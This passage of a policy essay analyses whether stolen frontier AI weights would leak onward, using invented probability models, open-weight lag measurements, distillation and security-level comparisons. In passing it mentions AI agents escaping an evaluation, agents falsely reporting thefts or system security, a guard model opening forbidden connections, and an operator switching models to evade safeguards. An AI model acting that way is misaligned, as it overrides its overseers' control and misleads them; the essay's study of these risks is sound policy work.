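AI may also weaken encryption, which a thief would need when moving the weights. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reported that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It named no algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public. But a spy service can record and store encrypted traffic. If someone later turned such a discovery into a practical attack, the service could decrypt a transfer that had looked safe when the thief made it, and obtain the weights.

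### Why easier attacks could bring in worse thieves

Besides reducing the number of thefts, strong defences may keep out careless thieves whom weak defences would let in. This would happen if the groups that can get past strong defences are also unusually good at keeping secrets.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups want a model's weights. Three are careful, and each would have a 20 percent chance of losing the stolen weights to someone else while the weights still mattered. The other seven are careless, and each would have a 70 percent chance. Only the careful groups can steal the weights when defence is strong, but all ten can when attack is easy. Easy attack might also help outsiders steal the weights from the thief, which would raise the two chances to, say, 35 and 85 percent.

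| Conditions | Calculation | Expected chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence, so only the three careful groups can steal | 20% | 20% |
| Easy attack, so any of the ten might be the thief | (3 × 20% + 7 × 70%) ÷ 10 | 55% |
| Easy attack that also makes it easier to rob the thief | (3 × 35% + 7 × 85%) ÷ 10 | 70% |

The change in who the thief is accounts for 35 points of the 50-point rise from top to bottom, and the greater danger to the stolen weights accounts for the other 15.

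The calculation assumes that all ten groups are equally likely to be the thief once they are able to steal the weights, but the skilled ones would probably succeed first. If each careful group were three times as likely to be the thief as each careless one, the 55 percent would fall to about 42 percent. The calculation also assumes a single thief, but there could be several if attacks are easy. If one careful and one careless group both stole the weights and guarded them independently, the chance of at least one leak would be 76 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.3), even without the higher rates.

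The most important assumption is that groups better at stealing the weights are also better at keeping the stolen file from others. If the two skills were unrelated, the groups able to beat strong defences would protect the file no better than the rest, and the expected chance of a leak would be 55 percent from the start. Easier attacks would then increase the number of thieves without lowering their average ability to protect the file. The chance would still rise to 70 percent if the thieves also became easier to rob.

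### Are good attackers good at custody?

Slayton's work gives the assumption some support. In the Belfer Center summary, Slayton calls the skills for attack and defence "very similar", because defenders need to understand how to break into systems and often test their own by trying to break in. An organisation that manages complicated technology well should be better at both. But in the response to a reviewer, Slayton lists a question for further research, which is whether the two sets of skills can be told apart.

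Lohn thinks people easily overstate how similar attack and defence are. Restricting who can open a file and requiring a second proof of identity at login are purely defensive tasks, and a hacker can have a long career without doing either. The CIA employed some of the world's most skilled attackers and still failed to monitor the network where they built their tools.

Artex offers better evidence about the least skilled attackers. The tool doesn't need to be reachable from the internet, yet Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found 1,465 machines with its control page publicly visible. About 650 of them had identical set-ups, leaving roughly 815 that looked like separate installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. More than 800 had no password, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems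 with Artex tool found online*. Check Point found ten that exposed their entire databases, including the operators' instructions and the AI models they used.

The people who attacked South Korean banks that autumn made a similar mistake. They left their instructions to the AI and records of their sessions in open folders, which helped CrowdStrike find them. The folders had been open for about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Anyone who had left a weights file there would have lost control of it.

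Censys said that some of the exposed copies may belong to legitimate security testers, and a scan can't count operators who hid their copies. The share of Artex's users who are careless is therefore unknown. But the counts show that a tool which makes attacks easy can reach hundreds of people who don't protect their own machines.

States can also acquire the ability to attack without learning to protect what they steal. The NCSC said in spring 2026 that more than half of the world's countries have bought tools for breaking into networks, according to a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting. A country that buys such a tool from a surveillance company gets the company's skill at breaking in, but the purchase doesn't train the officials who will store the stolen data.

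Skill at stealing weights therefore probably goes with skill at guarding them when thieves' resources differ greatly, but only weakly among the strongest states. The average thief would be much more careless if easier attacks let amateurs and gangs steal frontier weights, but might hardly change if they only let Russia do what the United States and China already can.

### One locked room

A thief can avoid many of these attacks by keeping the weights offline. Schneier (2017), in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, gives two main reasons why attack is easier than defence on the internet. Modern networks are very complex, and the attacker picks the time and method while the defender has to prepare for everything. Neither reason applies much to two servers in a locked room, which have little to misconfigure and which an attacker can reach only through the door, equipment deliveries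 or staff.

The AI tools that the NCSC described search for systems they can reach from the internet, so they would not find weights kept in a room with no internet connection. Their success in 2026, like the break-ins at hackers' everyday servers, is therefore poor evidence about how secure such a room would be.

Vaults help careful thieves much more than they help containment overall. Suppose the three careful groups in the example keep the model offline, so their chance of a leak stays at 20 percent, while the careless groups' chance still rises to 85 percent. The expected chance of a leak is then about 66 percent instead of 70, because most of the danger comes from thieves who would never build a vault.

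Attackers could also target the people who work in a secure facility. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable expected AI to improve phishing, faked voices and impersonation, which exploit human trust and don't require a software flaw. An operator might carry a drive out of the building after a convincing fake call from a superior. Lohn also considers agents that could operate inside an isolated network without outside instructions. A room that runs a frontier model has the large amount of computing power such an agent would need, but the agent would still need a way to get terabytes of data out.

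### The stolen model as a guard

The thief could also use the stolen model to defend its own systems. Nobody would be screening the thief's requests, so it could have the model look for flaws in those systems, read logs and watch for intruders. Lohn argues that if expert-level AI became widely available, any organisation could protect itself about as well as the best-defended large companies do now. Small organisations might become harder targets than large ones, since they have less to defend. Britain's NCSC also plans a national "Cyber Shield" that will use frontier AI to detect and respond to attacks, according to FutureScot.

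A ten-member gang with a stolen frontier model would be an extreme version of Lohn's small organisation. Even if it had never had a security team, it could now get something close to one by running a few more copies of the model. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a gang's past carelessness predicts how it would guard a model.

How much the stolen model helps guard its own weights depends on who is attacking. Against a criminal with a cheap open-weight model, the thief would have the stronger AI. But a superpower would have newer models and many more chips, and its advantage would grow as the stolen model aged. The stolen model could also make mistakes. Lohn warns that attackers can deceive AI defenders, and agents that falsely reported carrying out thefts might also falsely report that a system was secure. The model also can't stop a gang member from walking out with the weights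 on a drive.

The model itself could also break containment. To guard a network, it needs access to that network, and its new owner may have removed the training that restrained it. OpenAI couldn't keep its agents inside an evaluation, and a gang would have far less experience of controlling them. An agent with access to the weights could open a connection that the thief meant to keep closed, in order to get outside resources for a task. A careful thief could run the guard on separate machines, away from the weights, but it could then see only part of what it was supposed to protect.

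Containment also depends on the thief making the effort to secure its own systems. Artex's operators had agents that could find exposed databases and weak passwords on other people's machines, yet hundreds of Artex installations had no password. In 2025 the NCSC predicted a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. A gang with a frontier model could use it to keep pace, but many gangs would probably use it to make money first.

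### Finding out who has the weights

Anyone who wants to steal the weights must first learn who has them, which protects thieves more than it protects companies. Lohn notes that most targets are easy to find because they have to offer a service, whereas attackers try to stay hidden.

Using the model for hacking would make a thief easier to detect. In October and early November 2026, AI agents running on Artex sent requests to decoy servers that Amazon had set up to look like popular AI services. The requests contained records of the agents' own campaigns, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The attackers had unknowingly exposed their operations to Amazon. An agent running on stolen weights could expose the thief in the same way.

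Check Point's ten open databases are even more relevant, because they listed the models each operator was using. In one case, an operator set off the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and switched to more permissive Chinese models, according to IT-Online. An operator with stolen weights that lacked those safeguards would have had no reason to switch, and anyone who read the database could have seen an unreleased or restricted model listed there.

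Large spy services already break into networks before they know what they want from them, and cheap attacks would let smaller groups do the same. An intruder would easily notice a two-terabyte file on a machine full of AI chips. The thief would then lose the weights to someone who had never suspected the thief had them, but only if the weights were on a machine that outsiders could reach.

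## How fast would the weights spread, and would open models catch up first?

A leak matters only until outsiders can download an equally capable open-weight model. The number of groups that benefit from stolen weights before then depends on how quickly the weights leak from each holder and how quickly open models catch up.

### A simple model of leaks

If a holder of the weights has a constant leak rate of h per year, the chance that it has lost them to someone else within t years is 1 − e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.5 a year, or one leak every two years on average, the chance of a leak within six months is 22 percent. At a rate of 2 a year, or one leak every six months on average, it is 63 percent. The second figure is below 100 percent because some holders will go much longer than the average without a leak.

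Both rates are invented. The higher one might suit a gang, and the lower one a state with a single locked room.

New holders can leak the weights too. If each leak creates one new holder and every holder leaks at the same rate, h, the expected number of holders grows exponentially, from one at the start to exp(ht) after t years. At 2 leaks per holder per year, that is about 2.7 holders after six months and 7.4 after a year. At 0.5 leaks per holder per year, it is about 1.3 and 1.6.

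Outcomes vary widely around these averages. After a year at the higher rate, there is a 14 percent chance that the first thief is still the only holder, and a roughly even chance that there are no more than five holders. The average is higher than five because when the weights leak early, the new holders have time to leak them too.

If any holder publishes the weights, containment ends for good because nobody can recall the copies. Publication becomes more likely as the number of holders grows. If each of seven holders has a 10 percent chance per year of publishing the weights (another invented figure), the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 52 percent (1 − 0.9^7). One angry employee or one unpaid gang could publish them even if most of the holders were careful.

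In practice, new holders would appear gradually, which lowers the risk of publication in the first year. If each holder leaks the weights privately at a rate of h per year and publishes them at a rate of p per year, the chance that nobody has published by time t is (h + p) ÷ (h + p × exp((h + p)t)). With h at 2 and p at 0.1, the chance of publication within a year is about 25 percent, compared with about 10 percent if the first thief never lost the weights to anyone else.

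The constant leak rate is probably the least realistic assumption. The real rate would probably be highest in the first weeks, before the thief can move the file into a vault, and might rise again when a better model is about to appear. Early leaks increase the number of holders most, so a high leak rate in the first month could matter more than a high rate throughout the second year.

The holders' leaks would also be correlated. One broker could sell to several customers, and one intelligence service could steal from several holders through the same software flaw. Leaks would then come in clusters, with many thefts leading to no further spread and a few leading to a great deal. Holders might become more careful after seeing someone else lose the weights, or stop guarding a file that others already have. The spread can't continue indefinitely, because only so many groups both want a frontier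 model and have the chips to run it.

Nobody would know the first thief's leak rate in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 leaks a year. If a year passes without a leak, the chance that the lower rate is correct rises from 50 to 82 percent. A long period without leaks would therefore be reassuring if outsiders could confirm it, but a private sale might leave no sign.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

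Researchers measure the open-weight lag by taking an open model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

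This method measures a past gap, but a thief would want to know how long its stolen model will stay ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368. Nobody knows when an open model will reach 368. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the same warning about June's figures: the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 was already well ahead of both.

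The research organisation Epoch AI averages the daily lag over a period, so the result depends less on when a particular model came out. It found an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

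Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, got a similar result in September. It used METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the lag was about six months and had been for several years.

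The lag looks longer on tests that developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. A likely reason is that open developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in July 2026 that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had written (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*). Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released six months earlier.

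For a gang, the lag in hacking ability matters most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. It found that the best open models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag at the top of that range for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability made in April by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

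The lag shows little sign of disappearing soon. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on that date. Dborin doubted the projection because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. As of 3 December, the lag Raschka measured on a related index was 93 days.

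The lag could grow if developers stopped publishing their best models. Alexander writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and thinks governments would ban them after a serious incident. Models published before a ban would still exist, but a newer stolen model would stay ahead of them for longer.

Open models are also hard to run. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's file takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for serving it. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server is ten points below the best open model overall. But this doesn't make stolen weights much more attractive, because a frontier model is probably about as large, and a gang would need similar hardware to run it.

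### Models that nobody has released

These measurements all start from the day a company releases a closed model, but a thief could steal the weights before then. If a thief stole a finished model a year before its release, and open models matched it six months after release, the thief would have an 18-month lead. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because companies don't always release their best models.

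CAISI's results show how much a restricted model can widen the gap. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the comparison, scored 41 percent. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the general public, scored 57 percent.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how far ahead their internal models are. The eighteen-month lead is an illustration and is probably long by current standards. But an unreleased model might take longer to match, because outsiders can't train their own models on its answers.

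### Catching up without stealing weights

That kind of training, called distillation, is one of the main ways open models catch up. It can pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one with little loss of performance, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American officials and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

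The NSA, CISA (the US cyber defence agency) and the FBI made the official accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory. They allege that six named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say that distillation makes developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper, but don't say by how much.

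Either the advisory's dates or its list of models must be wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Epoch AI's records show that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

Anthropic's figures support the general claim, though the company has a commercial interest in making it. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. In June the company told US senators that Alibaba alone had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Its later threat report raised Alibaba's total to more than 151 million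 between May and July, and added more than 23 million for Moonshot, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Part of that increase may come from exchanges Anthropic had missed earlier.

Distillation can be quick. The US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Raschka's figures show that Fable 5 was available by 9 June, and Moonshot had said it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July. If it kept to that date, a model trained partly on Fable 5's answers was available to download within about two months.

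A developer can slow open models' progress by making its own model harder to copy. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 instead. Such defences may help explain why open models are further behind on hacking than on most general tests, although one failed attempt is weak evidence.

Distillation needs chips and engineers, so a gang usually has to wait for a company to do it and publish the result.

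A leak could also make distillation easier. An AI company that obtained stolen weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, without needing fake accounts or having its requests blocked. It would also see the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide from customers. It could then train a model on those answers and publish it as its own work. Outsiders would get much of the stolen model's ability even though nobody had published the stolen weights.

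Research ideas can leak too, and they are harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that ideas are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a careless remark at a conference can give one away. The experts they consulted thought attackers at every level, including amateurs, could very feasibly use people to get such secrets.

Stolen ideas could save a rival a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that pace, matching a given model takes about 60 percent of the original computing power after six months and about 21 percent after 18 months. A rival with leaked ideas could get those savings sooner. Like distillation, however, leaked ideas mainly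 help groups that can train a large model.

Falling costs can make stolen weights less attractive even before open models match them. The price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, according to Mozilla's figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but a criminal who wants to attack thousands of poorly defended companies might still prefer it.

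### Two cases

The table gives results for two thefts at both leak rates. In the first, a thief steals a model on the day of its release, and open models match it six months later. In the second, the thief takes an internal model that open models will not match for 18 months. Only the row on publication uses the invented publication rate of 0.1 a year for each holder.

| Before open models catch up | Released model, leak rate 0.5 | Released model, leak rate 2 | Internal model, leak rate 0.5 | Internal model, leak rate 2 |
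|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first thief loses the weights | 22% | 63% | 53% | 95% |
| Expected number of holders at the end | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 20 |
| Chance that someone publishes the weights | 6% | 8% | 20% | 52% |
| Expected time that later holders have the weights, added together | 0.8 months | 4.3 months | 8.8 months | 96 months |

The last row adds up the time each later holder has with the model before open models match it, so two holders with three months each count as six months. In years, it is (exp(ht) − 1) ÷ h − t. At the higher leak rate, tripling the lead from six to 18 months makes this total about 22 times larger. A long lead gives later holders time to use the model and to leak it again, whereas a short one leaves them little time with it even if the thief is careless.

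Twenty holders is not a realistic forecast. There may not be 20 groups that want the model, can run it and can reach someone who has it. Somebody is also slightly more likely than not to have published the weights by then, which would make the number of private holders irrelevant.

For the released model, open models are more likely than not to catch up before the first leak unless the thief's leak rate is above about 1.4 a year. For the internal model, the threshold is only about 0.46 a year, so the weights would probably leak from even the more careful thief in the table before open models caught up.

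The results for the released model depend heavily on which measurement of the lag is right. With a three-month lag, close to Raschka's latest figure, the chance of a leak is 12 percent at the lower rate and 39 percent at the higher one. With a nine-month lag, in the middle of the range for private tests, the chances are 31 and 78 percent. A later theft also leaves less time for leaks. If the lag is six months but the thief takes the weights two months after release, the chances fall to 15 and 49 percent.

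A thief's leak rate might differ between the two cases. It would have more reason to hoard an internal model, but rivals who found out about the model would also try harder to get it. The thief would need a leak rate of about 0.17 a year, or one leak every six years, to keep the risk over 18 months down to the 22 percent that the more careful thief faces over six months.

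## What does a likely leak do to the value of protecting weights?

The harm from a theft depends on who ends up with the weights as well as on who steals them. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, the most senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about their companies' defences and about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get their models' weights. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, the letters warned that the American lead in AI could vanish if China stole an advanced model's weights, and that all of humanity could be at risk if a hostile group outside any government stole them.

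A rival state becomes more competitive as soon as it has the weights, even if nobody else ever gets them. The danger from wide access grows with the number of holders, because one reckless or malicious holder could be enough to cause a disaster. Khanna's letters link each harm to a different thief, but through secondary proliferation, weights that China stole could later reach the kind of group that Khanna fears most.

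### What a rival state gains

In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, given to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) says that China had little reason to steal AI models until recently, but that its motives are growing. The best models now help with hacking. In 2025 the company XBow topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, ahead of every human. China also couldn't test Anthropic's Mythos, which was not on general sale, so it would have had to steal the model to learn what it could do. Lohn adds that the laboratories hold a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws. A thief who took only the weights would not get that list, but could use the model to find flaws.

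A leak from China would add little to this first harm and might even reduce it, since Chinese hackers would no longer be the only outsiders with the model. The extra damage would come from whoever got the weights next.

### What wide access adds

People who worry about wide access mostly fear biological weapons and cyberattacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss what "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, could do with advanced AI. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a capable model could guide a similar group towards a pathogen, which, unlike sarin, can spread by itself. Even with the model, such a group would still need materials, equipment and people able to do the laboratory work.

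Hacking needs less equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can run for years on software with known flaws, sometimes because the software's maker has gone out of business. A model that finds such flaws helps an attacker immediately, but helps a defender only once somebody installs a fix.

A new holder could also cause harm accidentally by losing control of the model, as OpenAI did with its agents in July 2026. Early attempts to build a destructive agent, such as ChaosGPT, failed, but those agents ran on much weaker models.

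A chip shortage limits some of these harms more than others. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on the number of its chips as well as the quality of its models, and they want governments to track chips partly to restrict rogue actors. Someone who gets the weights late and has two servers can't automate AI research or defraud millions of people at once. But getting advice on making a pathogen takes only one copy of the model and some conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this kind of misuse most, and a chip shortage offers the least protection against it.

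The groups that gain most from a leak are those with no other way to get a comparable model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) works this out for models that a developer chooses to publish, and the same reasoning applies to a leak. Suppose a group would otherwise find a good substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so its expected gain from free access at that time is e^(−λt) times the model's usefulness.

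Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who can steal, distill or buy a substitute. Free access today would add 39 percent of the model's usefulness to what they could otherwise expect to have a year from now. For opportunistic attackers, whose rate is close to zero, it would add nearly all of the model's usefulness.

Defenders also gain from free access. With Commey's assumed rate of 0.70, they gain 50 percent, more than the sophisticated adversaries. This is one argument for publishing models openly, but it mostly fails for stolen weights. The volunteers who maintain open-source software get nothing from a private sale between criminals, and even after a public leak, many hospitals and companies would be wary of running a stolen model.

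Some people in the industry worry more about too little access to AI than too much. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Anyone who agrees with Huang and Zuckerberg would expect less harm from a leak. But Huang and Zuckerberg are defending models that developers chose to publish, and a stolen model may be one that its developer judged too dangerous to release.

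### An example with two thieves

Suppose China and a group of weaker actors both want a model. The figures below are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary units. If the weights spread widely, that adds 40 units of harm, no matter who leaked them.

| | Chance of theft | Harm if the thief holds the weights | Chance that the thief then leaks them | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 × (10 + 0.2 × 40) = 5.4 |
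| Weaker actors | 0.2 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 × (5 + 0.7 × 40) = 6.6 |

Security that stops only the weaker actors would remove 6.6 of the 12 total units of harm, or 55 percent. Without the risk of onward spread, China would account for 3 units and the weaker actors for 1, so the same security would remove only 25 percent.

The change is larger in absolute terms than it looks from those percentages. Stopping the weaker actors prevents 1 unit of harm if nothing leaks and 6.6 if leaks are possible. A government that ignored leaks would value this protection at less than a sixth of its worth.

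The sum is slightly too high because it counts the 40 units twice if both thieves leak. If the two act independently, the chance that both leak is 0.06 × 0.14, or 0.84 percent, so the double counting adds about 0.3 units. Correcting for this brings the total down to 11.7 and the weaker actors' share to 54 percent.

The figure of 40 matters much more. It should be low if open-weight models will soon match the stolen model, and high if the stolen model is an internal one with a long lead. The next table varies only this figure and still includes the small double count.

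| Added harm if the weights spread | China's part | Weaker actors' part | Share removed by stopping weaker actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 40 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 55% |
| 100 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 63% |

The share never passes 70 percent, however terrible wide access would be, because China is the source of three in every ten expected leaks.

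### When stopping weaker thieves hardly helps

In the example, the chance that the weights spread widely is about 19 percent (1 − 0.94 × 0.86). Stopping the weaker actors cuts it to 6 percent. If China is both very likely to steal the weights and likely to leak them, stopping the weaker actors reduces that chance by much less.

| China steals | China then leaks | Chance of wide spread | Chance if weaker actors can't steal |
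|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 19% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 18% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 68% | 63% |

The reduction equals the chance that weaker actors steal and leak the weights (0.14) multiplied by the chance that China doesn't. If China will probably leak the model anyway, a second leak changes little. In the bottom row, stopping the weaker actors removes about 8 percent of the expected harm. Simply adding up the two thieves' harm would give 16 percent, so the double count becomes significant in that row.

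China almost certainly steals the weights in the middle row too, yet stopping everyone else still cuts the chance of wide spread by three quarters. Partial security is worthwhile when the thieves it fails to stop contain the weights. "China will get it anyway" is therefore a good argument against partial security only if you also expect China to lose control of them.

The Chinese hacking group APT31 seems to have kept its copy of an NSA exploit to itself for years, but Chinese contractors have leaked files and, according to the FBI, given outsiders access to stolen emails. This is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would guard a frontier model, so a leak chance of 0.2 is no better supported than 0.05 or 0.4.

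The calculation also assumes that groups that fail to steal the weights from the laboratory give up. North Korea might instead try to buy them from someone in China or steal them there. If such attempts raised China's chance of leaking the weights from 20 to 30 percent, the chance that they spread widely even after the weaker actors were stopped would be 9 percent instead of 6. Stopping those actors would still be worthwhile, but a little less so.

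### Is a superpower the greater worry?

Banerjee's view that states are more frightening thieves than weak attackers depends on how much harm each theft would do. In the example, a theft by China does an average of 18 units of harm, and a theft by a weaker actor does 33. China's theft would be worse only if its possession of the weights counted for more than 25 units of harm, rather than the 10 used in the example. Someone who expects AI to determine which country dominates the world could reasonably choose a figure that high.

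But Banerjee compares hacktivists and other amateurs with states in general. Russia and North Korea are states too, so the comparison gives no reason to discount them as thieves.

Better security may also be more effective against weaker thieves than against China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether the West should merge its most advanced AI projects, argues that making weights harder to steal reduces the number of actors able to steal them. China would be among the last to lose that ability, since it has some of the best hackers and the strongest motive. The note therefore considers a merger more likely to reduce proliferation than to reduce Chinese theft.

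Making theft harder should discourage China too, but a given increase in difficulty discourages a strong and determined attacker less than a weak one. A merger might also make China try harder by convincing it that the United States was racing ahead.

A leak from China is the bigger problem for this argument. Better security would leave fewer groups able to steal the weights from the laboratory, but the rest might still get them second-hand. Making weights harder to steal reliably reduces proliferation only if China prevents the ones it steals from spreading.

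### Should laboratories try to keep superpowers out?

Hendrycks and colleagues consider security that could stop a superpower implausible, and recommend enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders. Closing every route for espionage could take years. It would also mean removing many foreign researchers, and a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that driving them abroad would hurt the United States more than it helped. They also think that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody could take the weights back.

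Their wider strategy, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, depends on superpowers being able to see into each other's AI projects. Each state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this requires security strong enough to keep the models from non-state actors but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage one another's projects.

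That would be hard to achieve, because a spy service with enough access to sabotage a project might well have enough to copy the weights. The standoff would then leave at least two governments with frontier models, and the strategy protects the world from terrorists only if each government keeps its models from spreading. Barnett and Scher doubt the strategy for a separate reason, which is that it is hard to predict how visible the projects will be or how vulnerable to sabotage.

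The security that Hendrycks and colleagues propose also leaves a gap. They count small pariah states as rogue actors, but their proposal is meant to stop terrorists and insiders. It is close to SL3, which the two leading laboratories have roughly reached. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack and says that a developer could put them in place in stages within six to twelve months. Those controls would not be enough to stop a North Korean or Russian operation at OC4.

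The "weaker actors" in the example include such states, so stopping all of them would take SL4. If gangs and insiders accounted for half of the weaker actors' 6.6 units of harm, SL3 would remove about 28 percent of the total harm. Removing the rest of the weaker actors' 55 percent would take SL4.

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is more hopeful in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He agrees that a company can't keep everything from a determined state, and suspects that protecting most research ideas would cost too much. But he argues that weights are easier to protect, because the file is so large and so few people need direct access to it. A data centre could answer billions of requests while its equipment blocks any outgoing data that looks like a copy of the model.

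Brundage compares weights with the private keys that protect internet traffic. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and people all over the world rely on them every day, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. This is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because a key is tiny and can sit in a small, specialised device, while a frontier model has to run across many chips at once. Brundage admits that confidential computing was not yet ready for that.

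Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Brundage less than it first appears, because they object mainly to the burden of sealing off a whole company, and he wants to seal off only one file. If that can be done without too great a burden, it would stop China as well as weaker thieves, and nobody would need to guess how well China guards its secrets.

In the conference talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart describes co-leading a group of about 40 people who want US laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart argues that security would still matter if China caught up with American AI, partly because a rival could sabotage a leading project and other countries with strong hackers would still want the weights.

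The second reason fits the example well. If China had an equally good model of its own, it would gain almost nothing by stealing another, so the 10 units of harm would fall to about zero. Weaker actors would then account for 73 percent of the remaining harm, even if China kept stealing and leaking at the same rates. People who care about weight security only because of the race with China would see no point in it, although most of the danger in the example would remain.

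### Does anything else matter if models leak?

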